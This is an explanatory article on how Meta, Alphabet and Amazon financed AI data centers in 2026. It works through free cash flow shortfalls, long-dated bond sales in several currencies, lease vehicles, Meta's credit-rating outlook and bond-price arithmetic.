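# Bonds to 2065, private credit and off-balance-sheet deals: how Meta, Alphabet and Amazon financed AI data centers in 2026

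## Why cash stopped being enough, and the ways to pay for a data center

A data center is a building full of computers, with the power supply and cooling to keep them running. The largest ones for artificial intelligence (AI) cost tens of billions of dollars each. Companies that run very large data centers are called hyperscalers, and the main ones here are Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram), Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. For years most of them could pay for new buildings and chips with cash from advertising, online shopping and cloud computing (renting computer power to other businesses). In 2026 Meta, Alphabet and Amazon spent more than that cash could cover. They raised the rest from investors by selling bonds, some of which fall due in 2065 or later, selling new shares, and agreeing to rent data centers that other investors own and borrow against.

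### The gap

Operating cash flow is the cash a company's ordinary business brings in after paying wages, suppliers, interest and tax. Capital spending is what the company spends on property and equipment meant to last for years. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital spending. When it is negative, the company has to draw on its savings or get money from someone else. Meta, Alphabet and Amazon all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

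| Billions of dollars | Operating cash flow, Q3 2026 | Capital spending, Q3 2026 | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 | Capital spending, 2025 | Plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 | about 72 | 135–145 |
| Alphabet | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 | about 91 | 195–205 |
| Amazon | 42.4 | 75.9 | −33.5 | 128 | about 220 |
| Together | 117.5 | 162.2 | −44.7 | about 291 | 550–570 |

So for every dollar that came in, the three companies together spent about $1.38 on property and equipment. (The definitions differ a little. Meta counts some lease payments as capital spending, and Amazon subtracts incentives and the proceeds of equipment it sells.)

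Meta had the smallest shortfall. Its free cash outflow was $2.1 billion in the third quarter, compared with an inflow of $10.6 billion a year earlier (Xinhua, *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct*, 2026). The decline was gradual. Meta (2026) still reported free cash flow of $784 million for the second quarter, though that is very little for a company of its size. In the third quarter, Meta also recorded a $9.9 billion charge for a legal settlement over teenagers' mental health. The charge reduced profit immediately but reduces cash only when Meta pays the settlement.

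Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion in the same quarter that its free cash flow fell to negative $9.1 billion. Both were possible because of depreciation, which spreads the price of a building or a chip over the years it is used, even though the company pays for it up front. According to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, Alphabet deducted $8.4 billion of depreciation on property and equipment from its profit and spent $51.4 billion on new property and equipment. Most of the new spending will reduce profits in later years.

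Some of Alphabet's shortfall may be due to timing. Its operating cash flow fell 13% in the quarter even though operating income rose 30%, because $17.4 billion went into items such as inventory, taxes and bills that customers had yet to pay. Operating cash flow grew 13% over the first nine months, and free cash flow over twelve months was still positive, at $19.7 billion. But quarterly free cash flow was negative for the second time in a row, and capital spending had more than doubled in a year. Alphabet also raised $28.7 billion from notes (bonds) and $12.4 billion from new shares, together more than four times the shortfall.

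Amazon's gap was much the largest. At the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 董, in *-335亿美元！亚马逊的这个数字，“吓蒙”了市场*, set about $42.4 billion of operating cash flow against $75.9 billion of net capital spending, and noted that analysts had expected an outflow of only $7.7 billion. Amazon's long-term debt rose from $65.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $173.1 billion nine months later, while its cash fell from $86.8 billion to $55.8 billion. The company's own headline figures cover twelve months and look different for that reason: Amazon (2026) reported an outflow of $42.4 billion for the year to September, against an inflow of $14.8 billion for the year before. (That it matches the quarter's operating cash flow is a coincidence.)

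The full-year plans suggest that the third quarter was not an exception. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, put the 2026 spending of five large technology companies at up to $828 billion. Meta, Alphabet and Amazon account for roughly two thirds of that, and each plans to spend far more than in 2025. Some of the money goes to things other than AI. Amazon's $220 billion also covers robots and satellites, as D'Innocenzio (2026) noted in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. The plans may also not predict fourth-quarter spending exactly. Alphabet has to spend another $63–73 billion to meet its plan, more than in any quarter so far. Amazon had spent about $172 billion by the end of September, which leaves only $48 billion for the fourth quarter, over a third less than it spent in the third. 董 concluded that either Amazon will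 cut its spending sharply, which is hard to reconcile with its statements that demand exceeds supply, or its plan is already out of date.

Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to reach a low of around minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive again by 2029. Brill manages bonds at the investment firm Invesco, whose funds may hold this debt, and finds some reassurance in the companies' earnings. Since the end of 2024, their debt has grown by $365 billion, while their yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization have grown by $323 billion. This measure is useful for judging whether they can pay interest, but much less so for judging the cash shortfall, because it leaves out capital spending. The need for money could also last longer than Brill forecasts, since Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* estimates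 that AI data centers could require investment equal to 3.6% of GDP a year through 2032.

### The basic terms

A balance sheet lists what a company owns on a given date and how it has paid for it. Its assets are what it owns, such as cash, buildings, chips and stakes in other companies. Its liabilities are what it owes, including debt. The remainder is equity, which belongs to the shareholders. Assets always equal liabilities plus equity, so a company that adds a $10 billion building must show a matching change somewhere else. Most of what follows is about where that change appears and on whose balance sheet.

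A bond is a loan split into pieces that investors can buy and trade. The borrower pays fixed yearly interest, called the coupon, and repays the face value on a set date. As the bond's price changes, so does its yield, which is the yearly return to someone who buys at today's price and holds the bond to the end. Investors usually discuss borrowing costs in terms of the spread, which is the extra yield over a benchmark such as government bonds, measured in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). In late November 2026, Brill wrote, the average spread on highly rated company bonds was in the high 70s, or a little under 0.8 percentage points.

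A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to pay its debts in full and on time. The best rating is AAA (Aaa at Moody's), and anything from BBB- (Baa3 at Moody's) upward counts as investment grade. Bonds rated lower are called high-yield. Many insurers and funds have rules that limit their holdings of high-yield bonds, so a company that loses its investment-grade rating also loses buyers and has to pay a wider spread.

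In a share sale, a company creates new shares and sells them for cash, which it never has to repay. The buyers become part-owners, so existing shareholders own a smaller fraction of the company.

A lease is a contract to use something another party owns in return for rent. Tenants can lease a whole data center, in leases that run to billions of dollars, and the landlord often builds it for a single tenant.

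That landlord is often a special purpose vehicle, a company separate from the tenant that is set up to own one project and borrow against it. If the vehicle cannot pay, its lenders have a claim on the project and its contracts. Their claim on the tenant is limited to the rent and anything else the tenant has promised.

Private credit means loans and bonds that a borrower arranges directly with funds, insurers and asset managers rather than selling them in the public bond market. The two sides can tailor the terms to a single project. The debt is harder to resell, so lenders normally want a higher yield.

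### One data center, four ways to pay

This example uses an invented company with $100 billion of assets, including $30 billion of cash. It has $20 billion of debt and no other liabilities, so its equity is $80 billion. It wants a $10 billion data center. The interest rates below are also invented, and the calculations ignore tax and interest during construction.

| Way of paying | Company's balance sheet on day one | What the company owes each year | Who owns the building |
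|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Cash | Cash falls by $10bn, property rises by $10bn | Nothing | The company |
| (b) Its own bonds | Property and debt both rise by $10bn | $500m of interest, plus $10bn at the end of year 20 | The company |
| (c) New shares | Property and equity both rise by $10bn | Nothing fixed | The company, in which the new shareholders hold 5% |
| (d) A vehicle that borrows and leases | No change at signing; a lease liability of about $3.9bn once the building opens | About $900m of rent, for at least five years | The vehicle |

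If the company pays in **cash**, it swaps $10 billion for a building of equal value, so its total assets stay at $100 billion and its debt at $20 billion. It gives up the $400 million a year that the money would have earned in the bank at 4%. Its cash also falls from $30 billion to $20 billion, enough for two more such buildings.

**Bonds.** The company sells 20-year bonds with a 5% coupon, which raises its assets to $110 billion and its debt to $30 billion. The bondholders have a claim on the company as a whole, with no special claim on the data center. The company must therefore pay them even if the data center stands empty, and it can use the profits from all its other businesses to do so.

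**Shares.** Suppose the stock market values the company at $190 billion before the sale. (Market value can be well above the equity on the balance sheet because investors pay for future profits.) After selling $10 billion of new shares, the company is worth $200 billion and the new shareholders own 5% of it. The company owes them no fixed payment, since its board decides on dividends. But 5% of all future profit belongs to them, including profit from businesses unrelated to the data center. If the company earns $12 billion a year, their 5% is $600 million. That is more than the interest on the bonds, it grows if profits grow, and it has no end date.

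Outside investors set up a **special purpose vehicle** and put in $2 billion. The vehicle borrows the other $8 billion from private lenders at 6%, to be repaid in equal yearly installments over 20 years. It builds and owns the data center. The company signs a five-year lease that begins when the building is ready, with options to renew until year 20. The rent has to cover about $700 million a year for the lenders, plus another $200 million for the outside investors if they want 10% a year on their money.

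When the company signs the lease, it adds nothing to its balance sheet, because a lease on a building that is not yet ready for use appears only in a note to the accounts. Once the building opens, the company records the present value of the rent it has committed to pay as a liability, and an equal asset for the right to use the building. Five rent payments of $900 million, discounted at the 5% the company would pay on its own bonds, have a present value of about $3.9 billion. The $8 billion of debt stays on the vehicle's balance sheet unless the company controls the vehicle. In that case, accounting rules require the company to report the vehicle's assets and debts as its own, which is called consolidation.

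The $900 million annual rent also pays off the vehicle's loan, while the bond's $500 million in annual interest leaves $10 billion to repay at the end, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. If the company borrowed the $10 billion at 5% and repaid it in equal installments over 20 years, it would pay about $800 million a year. Using the vehicle therefore costs the company roughly $100 million a year more, and after 20 years of rent it still doesn't own the building.

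The extra money buys the company protection if AI earns less than expected. Suppose that after five years the data center would sell for only $4 billion. A company that owns the building bears that loss, and if it paid with bonds, it still owes the full $10 billion. A company that rents can decline to renew its lease. The vehicle then has an empty building worth $4 billion and about $6.8 billion of debt. Its investors lose their stake, and its lenders are about $2.8 billion short.

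Lenders can do this calculation before they lend. They will either charge well over 6% or ask the company for a residual value guarantee, which is a promise to make up the shortfall, usually up to a cap, if the building turns out to be worth less than an agreed amount. If the guarantee covered the full $2.8 billion, the company would bear that part of the loss despite having reported no such debt.

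### Why a company might pay more to rent

Real deals look much like this example, with a few more parties. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, describes the common form. Several sponsors put equity into a vehicle, and the hyperscaler typically takes a minority stake. The vehicle sells its debt privately. The hyperscaler commits to a long lease or to buying the computing capacity, and may add guarantees.

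The most obvious motive is to report less debt. In the example, the company's balance sheet shows a $3.9 billion lease liability instead of the $10 billion of debt that bonds would have added, and it shows nothing until the building opens. Researchers at the BIS call this "shadow borrowing" because the obligations work much like debt but are largely left out of the company's accounts. The arrangement also replaces a large upfront payment with yearly expenses, and it makes free cash flow look better during construction because the vehicle does the capital spending.

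A company may also hope that using a vehicle will protect its credit rating, since agencies compare debt with earnings when they set one. But agencies can read the notes to the accounts and add leases and guarantees to the company's debt in their own calculations, so the vehicle probably reduces reported debt more than it protects the rating. The vehicle's own debt can also be investment grade if a highly rated tenant has promised to pay the rent and perhaps guaranteed part of the building's value.

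Leasing also makes it easier for the company to leave. Nobody knows how much computing power customers will want in ten years, or whether a building designed around today's chips will suit later ones. A five-year lease with options to renew lets the company put off part of the decision about how long to stay. But the easier it is for the company to leave, the more the lenders will ask for in interest or guarantees. With a large enough guarantee, the company has in effect borrowed the money itself, so working out who carries the risk requires reading the guarantee as well as the lease.

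Access to other lenders may matter most when a company needs money on this scale. Funds that buy public bonds usually cap how much of any one borrower's debt they hold, however good its rating. As a company sells more bonds, it has to offer a wider spread to attract buyers, which also lowers the price of its existing bonds. Private credit funds and insurers are another source of money. Paying an extra percentage point on $8 billion of private debt can make sense if another public bond would raise the cost of the company's other borrowing.

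The cheaper ways of paying also have limits. A company can spend its cash without anyone's consent, but Amazon used up more than a third of its cash in nine months. Bonds are usually the cheapest outside money for a company with a high rating, and in the United States interest generally reduces the tax bill. But the payments are due even in a bad year, and bond investors have started to mind the borrowing. Brill cited the widening spread on Oracle's debt as an example. New shares require no fixed payments, so they are the safest choice if the spending goes wrong, but they are expensive for existing shareholders if it goes well.

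Lenders to the vehicles have also become choosier. By late 2026, according to Brill, they wanted faster repayment, stronger protection in the leases and more collateral, and they preferred finished data centers to building sites. Each demand reduces the freedom that the company was paying for.

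## Meta's November 2026 bonds, due as late as 2065

Meta sold its first bonds in August 2022. In the first week of November 2026, it sold about $25.1 billion of bonds in two days, first in dollars and then, for the first time, in euros. About two weeks earlier, its chief financial officer had told analysts that the company had no specific financing plans to announce.

### What Meta sold

Companies usually split a large bond sale into tranches, pieces with different due dates and coupons, to suit investors such as banks, which may want their money back in five years, and life insurers, which have to make payments decades from now. Meta agreed on November 3 to sell $15 billion of dollar notes in five tranches and completed the sale on November 5. Its filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission lists $3.25 billion due in 2031 at 5.85% and the same amount due in 2033 at 6.25%, according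 to 东方财富网's *Meta将通过五期美元债券发行募资150亿美元* (2026). The other three tranches total $8.5 billion. The dollar notes come due as late as 2056 and pay coupons of up to 7.5%, according to Rijo's *AI's debt bill* (2026).

Meta set the terms of the euro notes on November 4 and completed the sale on November 12. Rijo (2026), in *Meta borrows €9bn in euros, at up to 6.4% until 2065*, took the details from the prospectus supplement and Meta's Form 8-K, the report that American companies file after a major event. The last column below is calculated from the amounts and coupons.

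| Euro notes due | Amount | Coupon | Price per €100 of face value | Interest per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | €1.75bn | 4.300% | €99.914 | €75.3m |
| 2033 | €1.25bn | 4.650% | €99.977 | €58.1m |
| 2035 | €1.00bn | 4.900% | €99.803 | €49.0m |
| 2038 | €1.75bn | 5.400% | €99.774 | €94.5m |
| 2044 | €1.75bn | 6.050% | €99.988 | €105.9m |
| 2065 | €1.50bn | 6.400% | €99.446 | €96.0m |
| Together | €9.00bn | 5.32% on average | €99.820 on average | €478.8m |

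Buyers paid €8.98 billion in all. The banks kept €19.5 million as their fee, which left Meta with €8.96 billion before other expenses. The minimum purchase is €100,000, so the buyers are mostly institutions.

The 2065 notes make up only about 7% of the $25.1 billion, and around two fifths is due by 2033. Meta also raised more than the market had expected. While the dollar sale was under way, *Meta拟发行150亿美元跨境债 认购订单达发行规模3.9倍* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, put the whole plan at $20 billion.

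The dollar notes pay much more than the euro notes, at 5.85% against 4.30% for those due in 2031 and 6.25% against 4.65% for those due in 2033. Most of that gap probably exists because interest rates in general were higher in dollars than in euros, so it doesn't mean that European investors trusted Meta more. Borrowing in euros also exposes Meta to changes in the exchange rate. If it converts the €9 billion into dollars to spend in the United States and the euro then rises by 10%, the debt grows by about $1 billion in dollar terms. Income from European advertisers offsets some of this risk, and Meta can pay banks to take on the rest.

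Meta pays $393 million a year in interest on the two dollar tranches due in 2031 and 2033. If the other three dollar tranches pay between 6.25% and 7.5%, interest on all five is $0.9–1.0 billion a year, and interest on both sales is about $1.5 billion a year.

### Record orders at a high yield

Investors placed €53 billion of orders for the €9 billion of euro notes, the most for any company's bond sale in Europe. The previous record was €31 billion, for the brewer AB InBev in 2016. Despite this demand, Meta paid clearly more to borrow than Alphabet, which had attracted far fewer orders for the euro bonds it sold two days earlier. Ehsan (2026) compared the two deals in *Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros*.

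| | Meta | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Date of pricing | November 4 | November 2 |
| Amount | €9bn | €6bn |
| Orders | €53bn | just over €17bn |
| Orders per euro sold | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| Yield, notes due 2038 (Meta) and 2039 (Alphabet) | 5.426% | 4.894% |
| Spread, notes due 2044 (Meta) and 2045 (Alphabet) | 263 basis points | 185 basis points |
| Moody's rating and outlook | Aa3, stable | Aa2, stable |
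| S&P rating and outlook | AA-, negative | AA+, stable |

The spreads are measured over mid-swaps, a standard benchmark for euro interest rates. Across the maturities that Ehsan could match, Meta's spreads were 1.39 to 1.50 times Alphabet's. Its yields were only 1.07 to 1.14 times as high, because both companies' yields include the same benchmark rate. The 78-basis-point gap between the companies' notes due in 2044 and 2045 cost Meta about €14 million a year on that tranche. The comparison is imperfect because the due dates differ by some months and Meta was new to euro investors, but Meta paid more at every maturity.

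The borrower paying the higher spread could attract more orders because of how banks sell bonds. The banks announce a generous spread, collect orders, and then narrow the spread for as long as they think enough buyers will stay. They opened the euro sale at about 140 basis points on the shortest tranche and about 370 on the longest, and finished at 103 and 333, according to 每经网's *Meta启动首次欧元债券发行* (2026). If every tranche moved by the same 37 basis points, the strong demand saved Meta about €33 million a year. But the opening spreads were high, and high opening spreads attract orders. 정 (2026), in *메타, 미·유럽서 잇따라 회사채 발행⋯34조원 조달* on the Korean news site inews24, cited Bloomberg's view that even investors wary of AI found the yield hard to ignore.

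The totals also overstate how much investors want to buy. An investor who expects to receive a sixth of an order has good reason to ask for six times the amount they want, and anyone can withdraw their order as the spread narrows.

Meta's own history supports the same point. The October and April figures in this table come from Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sells $25 Billion of Debt as Investor Worry, Fatigue Builds* (2026).

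| Meta's sale | Amount | Peak or reported orders | Orders per unit sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, dollars | $30bn | about $125bn | 4.2 |
| April 2026, dollars | $25bn | $96bn | 3.8 |
| November 2026, dollars | $15bn | $58bn | 3.9 |
| November 2026, euros | €9bn | €53bn | 5.9 |

Orders per dollar of bonds hardly changed between April and November, but Meta had to pay a much wider spread over US government bonds. Spreads had already widened in April, when Meta paid more than in October on nearly all of its six tranches. 金融界 reported that in November the spread on the notes due in 2056 was 2.2 percentage points, nearly 0.9 points more than in April, even after the banks had narrowed it by 0.3 points during the sale. The spread is therefore a better guide to what investors think of Meta than the order book, which mostly shows that the banks set the spread wide enough.

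Part of the wider spread may be a new-issue concession, the extra yield a borrower offers on a new bond compared with its bonds already trading. A concession is worth a lot on long bonds. If Meta offered 10 basis points on the 2065 notes and they then traded in line with comparable debt, buyers would gain about 1.4% almost at once, or €21 million on the tranche. A gain like that attracts orders from funds that don't plan to hold the notes for long. Meta would pay an extra €1.5 million a year until 2065 for the concession.

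The concession on the euro sale cannot be measured directly because Meta had no older euro bonds for comparison, so investors had to judge the price against Alphabet's bonds or Meta's dollar debt. In the dollar sale, the 0.9-point rise since April combines any concession with a general fall in what investors would pay for Meta's debt. The 37-point narrowing is the difference between the banks' opening offer and the final terms, not a concession.

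The large supply of new bonds is another reason for the higher price. 金融界 reported that AI companies rushed to sell bonds in the days around Meta's sale, and cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that a group of hyperscalers and smaller AI cloud companies will invest almost $4.5 trillion over three years. An investor who expects Meta to borrow more soon has little reason to accept a thin spread now. Debt for individual projects had already become more expensive by July, when a Meta data center project borrowed $12.5 billion at a higher rate than a similar deal a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *The Price to Finance the AI Data Center Boom Is Rising* (2026).

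Most of the spread must compensate lenders for things other than expected default losses: uncertainty over four decades, the difficulty of reselling a long bond, the flood of similar debt, and the risk that the price falls a long way before the bond is repaid. As a rough rule, the spread needed to cover expected losses equals the yearly chance of default times the share of the money lost in a default. If lenders would lose 60%, and the spread of 3.33 points covered only expected losses, Meta's chance of default would be 5.5% every year, or nearly 90% by 2065, which hardly anyone believes about a company rated AA-.

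### What the 2065 notes can cost Meta and their buyers

The 2065 notes pay €96 million in interest a year. The first payment, in February 2027, covers only about three months and is followed by 38 full annual payments. Interest over the full term comes to about €3.7 billion, or 2.4 times the €1.5 billion Meta borrowed. Including repayment of the principal, Meta pays about €5.2 billion.

That total overstates what the payments are worth today, because a euro in 2065 is worth far less than a euro now. Discounted at 6.4% a year, all the payments are worth about €1.5 billion today, which is what buyers lent. The final repayment accounts for only about €140 million of this, and interest accounts for the rest, more than 90%.

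A buyer who holds the notes to the end gets every payment if Meta stays solvent. A buyer who may have to sell earlier also has to care about the price, which falls when yields rise. Duration measures by how much: it is roughly the percentage by which a bond's price falls when its yield rises by one percentage point. For a bond that trades at face value and pays interest once a year,

duration = [1 − (1 + y)^(−n)] / y

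where y is the yield and n the number of years left. With y = 0.064 and n = 38, (1.064)^(−38) is about 0.095, so the duration is 0.905 / 0.064, or about 14.1.

If yields on such debt rise from 6.4% to 7.4% soon after the sale, a new bond will pay €7.40 a year for every €100, while the old one pays €6.40. The holder of the old bond therefore receives €1 a year less for 38 years. At 7.4%, the present value of that shortfall is [1 − (1.074)^(−38)] / 0.074, or €12.62, so the price of the old bond falls from €100 to about €87.40, a loss of 12.6%. On the whole tranche, the loss is €189 million, almost two years of interest.

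The loss is smaller than the duration of 14.1 suggests because duration is exact only for tiny changes in yield. If yields fell to 5.4%, the price would rise by 16%, which is more than the duration suggests.

Meta's first bonds have already lost value as yields rose. In August 2022 Meta sold dollar notes due in 2062 with a coupon of 4.65% (*First Supplemental Indenture*, 2022). Two years later it had to pay 5.55% on notes due in 2064, according to the *Prospectus Supplement* for that sale. If investors now want 7.5% for lending to Meta until the 2060s, the 2062 notes are worth only about 65 cents on the dollar. Meta hasn't missed a payment. The lenders' loss comes from higher interest rates in general and a wider spread for Meta. Meta gained, because it borrowed at 4.65% and would now have to pay far more.

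### S&P's negative outlook

On October 30, four days before the dollar sale, S&P Global Ratings changed its outlook on Meta from stable to negative but kept the rating at AA-. A negative outlook means S&P may lower the rating within two years, according to IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026). AA- is the fourth-highest rating, and a one-step downgrade would still leave Meta far above high-yield.

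S&P revised Meta's outlook to negative mainly because it didn't know how much Meta would spend or when the spending would pay off. It forecasts capital spending of $140 billion in 2026 and more than $225 billion in 2027. It expects free cash flow of minus $39 billion in 2026 and minus $71 billion in 2027, according to *S&P Global revises Meta's outlook to 'negative' on AI spending* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Tuoi Tre News. Free cash flow could stay negative beyond 2028, and S&P expects Meta to cover all of that year's shortfall with debt.

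S&P's forecast for 2026 is much worse than Meta's own figures, which were close to zero for the second and third quarters combined. S&P must either expect a very expensive fourth quarter or count some payments that Meta leaves out.

In August, S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecast negative cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 for all six of the largest hyperscalers, a group in which S&P includes Meta and SpaceX. S&P didn't expect a recovery until 2029, and its models generally assumed that revenue would grow faster from 2028, according to findings republished by Channelwise. Yet Alphabet has kept its stable outlook. S&P treats Meta differently because it thinks Meta has fewer ways than its rivals to turn AI into income. Alphabet and Amazon already have paying customers for cloud computing. Meta's leaders have talked about subscriptions,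 transaction fees and perhaps advertising around its Muse models and personal AI agents, all of them still young. Meta told Reuters that it "respectfully" disagreed and saw "significant product and business opportunities".

S&P also thinks Meta's leverage, the ratio of its debt to its yearly earnings, could pass 1.0 as early as 2027, up from 0.1 in 2025. S&P has set 1.0 as the threshold for the AA- rating. It attributes the increase mainly to Meta leasing data center capacity instead of issuing debt, so leasing has done little to protect Meta's outlook.

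A debt of one year's earnings is still light for most companies. A rating can fall further, as Oracle's did earlier in 2026 when S&P cut it to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating. A downgrade of Meta wouldn't change the coupons in the table above, which are fixed until the notes fall due, but it would make new borrowing more expensive. If Meta borrowed the whole $71 billion that S&P expects it to need in 2027, each extra quarter of a percentage point in interest would cost about $178 million a year. But a judgment about the next two years covers only a small part of the risk for someone who bought the 2065 notes.

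### Early repayment and further borrowing

A company that borrows at 6.4% would want the option to repay early if rates fall. Meta's 2022 indenture has an article titled "Redemption at the Option of the Company", and companies with ratings like Meta's normally keep this right. It is usually less useful than it sounds, because until a few months before the due date the company normally has to pay a "make-whole" price, the present value of all remaining payments discounted at a government bond yield plus a small margin.

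The low discount rate makes that price very high. The 2065 notes yield about 3.3 points more than the euro benchmark, so the benchmark was around 3.1%. If a make-whole clause discounted the payments at 3.6%, Meta would have to pay more than €150 for every €100 it wanted to redeem soon after the sale. It might do so to remove debt that would complicate a merger, but refinancing would not save it money. In practice, Meta has borrowed at this rate for the long term, and buyers can count on the income. If the notes trade below face value, Meta can buy them back for less in the market.

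Covenants are promises in a bond contract that restrict what the borrower may do. Lenders to weak companies often insist on a cap on total debt. Lenders to highly rated companies rarely get one, and typically accept limits on pledging assets as security or protection if another company takes over the borrower. Meta's older bonds appear to put no tight limit on further borrowing, since the company sold about $80 billion of bonds between October 2025 and November 2026. It now owes bondholders roughly $109 billion by Rijo's count.

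Senior notes like these rank equally with Meta's other ordinary debt, so each new bond adds lenders with a claim on the same profits. Older lenders are protected because Meta wants to keep its credit rating and will need to borrow again, but that protection weakens if Meta decides that staying in the AI race matters more.

### Debt that outlasts the chips

One objection to borrowing until 2065 is that AI chips wear out or become outdated within a few years. In its 2025 accounts, Meta spread the cost of most servers over five and a half years. If Meta spent the €1.5 billion from the 2065 notes on servers, it would write off the servers by the middle of 2032 and still owe the full €1.5 billion for nearly 33 more years.

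The coupon also makes the servers look cheaper than they are. After electricity and other running costs, they would have to earn only €96 million a year to cover the interest, but about €332 million a year to also repay the €1.5 billion within five and a half years. A manager who compares the income from AI with the interest bill alone could believe, for as long as the servers last, that a losing investment was profitable.

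Some of the money goes to buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, which can serve several generations of chips. Much of the November debt is also short enough to match the life of the chips themselves. The 2031 notes, for example, fall due after little more than four years. Borrowing until 2065 is safer for Meta in one respect, because with short loans it would have to find new lenders every few years, perhaps during a panic, to keep financing long-lived assets.

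The more general reply is that Meta repays its bonds from its whole business, which gets most of its income from advertising. Meta reported third-quarter revenue of $64.6 billion, up 26% from a year earlier. Operating income fell 37% to $13.0 billion, but it would have risen to about $22.9 billion without the $9.9 billion legal charge. Even if Meta paid 6% on all $109 billion of its bonds, the interest would be $6.5 billion a year, about half its operating income for that one bad quarter. On these numbers the reply is right for now, and Meta could pay the interest on the November notes even if every server it bought with them turned out to be useless.

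Meta's advertising business may not protect lenders if the AI investment fails, because both could fail together. If people start spending time with another company's AI assistant and use Instagram less, Meta's AI spending will have failed, and its advertising income will shrink just when lenders need it most. Nobody can rule that out over 38 years, which is one good reason for a much wider spread on the 2065 notes than on the 2031 notes.

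The reply also fails if Meta keeps buying replacements with new long-term debt. Suppose it borrows €1.5 billion at 6.4% for a set of servers, and borrows the same amount again every five and a half years, each time for 38 years. Shortly before the first notes fall due, Meta is using its seventh set of servers. It owes €10.5 billion and pays €672 million of interest a year, with only one set still working. If it pays for the replacements out of earnings instead, it owes €1.5 billion throughout. Meta could borrow for a few years to get started and pay out of earnings later, but S&P forecasts that it will still be covering its entire shortfall with debt in 2028, which is closer to the case of repeated borrowing.

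Even a healthy advertising business may not be able to support all of Meta's other commitments. IANS reported that in October Meta disclosed more than $800 billion of committed future spending, almost half of it for leases that have not yet begun. The total equals about three years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. The payments are spread over many years, and some are for things Meta would need anyway. But like the bonds, the rent and purchase contracts are fixed claims on Meta's income, and they are several times larger.

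## Alphabet's 100-year bond and Amazon's borrowing in several currencies

On February 10, 2026, nine months before Meta sold its 2065 notes, Alphabet sold a £1 billion bond due in 2126. Amazon's longest bond of the year is due in 2076. Both companies also borrowed well beyond their usual lenders in the United States. During 2026, Alphabet sold bonds in seven currencies and Amazon in five.

### The bond due in 2126

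The 100-year notes are the longest of five sterling tranches, which Alphabet listed in a filing.

| Sterling notes due | Amount | Coupon |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | £0.75bn | 4.125% |
| 2032 | £1.25bn | 4.625% |
| 2041 | £1.25bn | 5.500% |
| 2058 | £1.25bn | 5.875% |
| 2126 | £1.00bn | 6.125% |

Alphabet pays £61.25 million a year in interest on the notes due in 2126. The spread was about 1.2 percentage points over British government bonds (gilts), according to Semafor's *Google goes long with 100-year bond* (2026). Investors ordered about five times the £5.5 billion on offer across the five tranches.

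Alphabet sold $20 billion of dollar notes the day before the sterling sale, and CHF 3.055 billion of Swiss franc notes alongside it. Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet Sells Almost $32 Billion Bonds as Tech Races to Fund AI* (2026) put the total at almost $32 billion in less than 24 hours, and described the sterling and Swiss franc sales as the largest ever by a company in those currencies.

Pension funds and life insurers are the natural buyers of very long bonds because they may owe payments to people now in their twenties. When interest rates fall, they must set aside more money today to meet those payments, so they want assets that rise in price at the same time, as long bonds do. Such bonds are scarce in sterling. Company bonds in that currency typically mature in about 13 years, according to the news site Catenaa, which cited the Bank of England. Most small savers can't buy the 2126 notes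 because the minimum purchase is £100,000.

### Sixty more years of interest

A bond due in 2126 is only slightly more sensitive to changes in interest rates than one due in 2066. The table uses the duration formula from the section on Meta's bonds and assumes a bond that trades at its face value of £100 and yields 6%.

| Years to repayment | Duration | Value today of the final £100 | Price if the yield rises to 7% | Price if the yield falls to 5% |
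|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.5 | £31.18 | £89.41 | £112.46 |
| 40 | 15.0 | £9.72 | £86.67 | £117.16 |
| 100 | 16.6 | £0.29 | £85.73 | £119.85 |

Extending the bond's maturity from 20 years to 40 adds 3.5 to its duration. The next 60 years add only 1.6, because payments that far away are worth very little today. Even a bond that paid £6 a year forever would have a duration of 16.7.

The last two columns help explain why a pension fund might prefer the longer bond. The 100-year bond loses £0.94 more than the 40-year bond if yields rise by one percentage point, but gains £2.69 more if they fall by the same amount. The fund's obligations also grow when yields fall.

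Some buyers are reassured by how soon the interest repays the purchase price. Deutsche Börse quoted a market participant named Brunner as saying that this takes 16 years for the 2126 notes. That's correct in cash terms, but the first 16 interest payments are worth only about 61% of the price when discounted at 6.125% a year.

### Whether the company lasts

The extra decades do add a risk that Alphabet won't be around to pay. If it paid all its interest until 2066 and then collapsed, leaving nothing for its lenders, a 40-year bond would already have been repaid, but the holder of the 100-year bond would lose everything still due. At today's prices, those remaining payments are worth about £9.30 of every £100 invested. For whoever held the bond in 2066, the loss would be close to total.

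Buyers of the 2126 notes get an extra quarter of a percentage point over the 2058 notes for taking this risk. Discounted at 5.875%, the rate on the 2058 notes, the payments on the 100-year notes are worth about £104.20 for every £100 of face value, which is about £4.20 more than buyers paid. Payments due after 2058 account for about £16.80 of that value. Buyers could therefore lose roughly a quarter of the value of those later payments and still do as well as they would have with the 2058 notes.

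If lenders recovered nothing, a yearly chance of failure of just under 2% from 2058 onward would produce that loss. At that rate, Alphabet would have nearly a three-in-four chance of failing before 2126, so the quarter point compensates lenders for more risk than its size suggests. The calculation is rough because it assumes that lenders want the same basic interest rate for 100 years as for 32, and no gilt runs for anywhere near 100 years.

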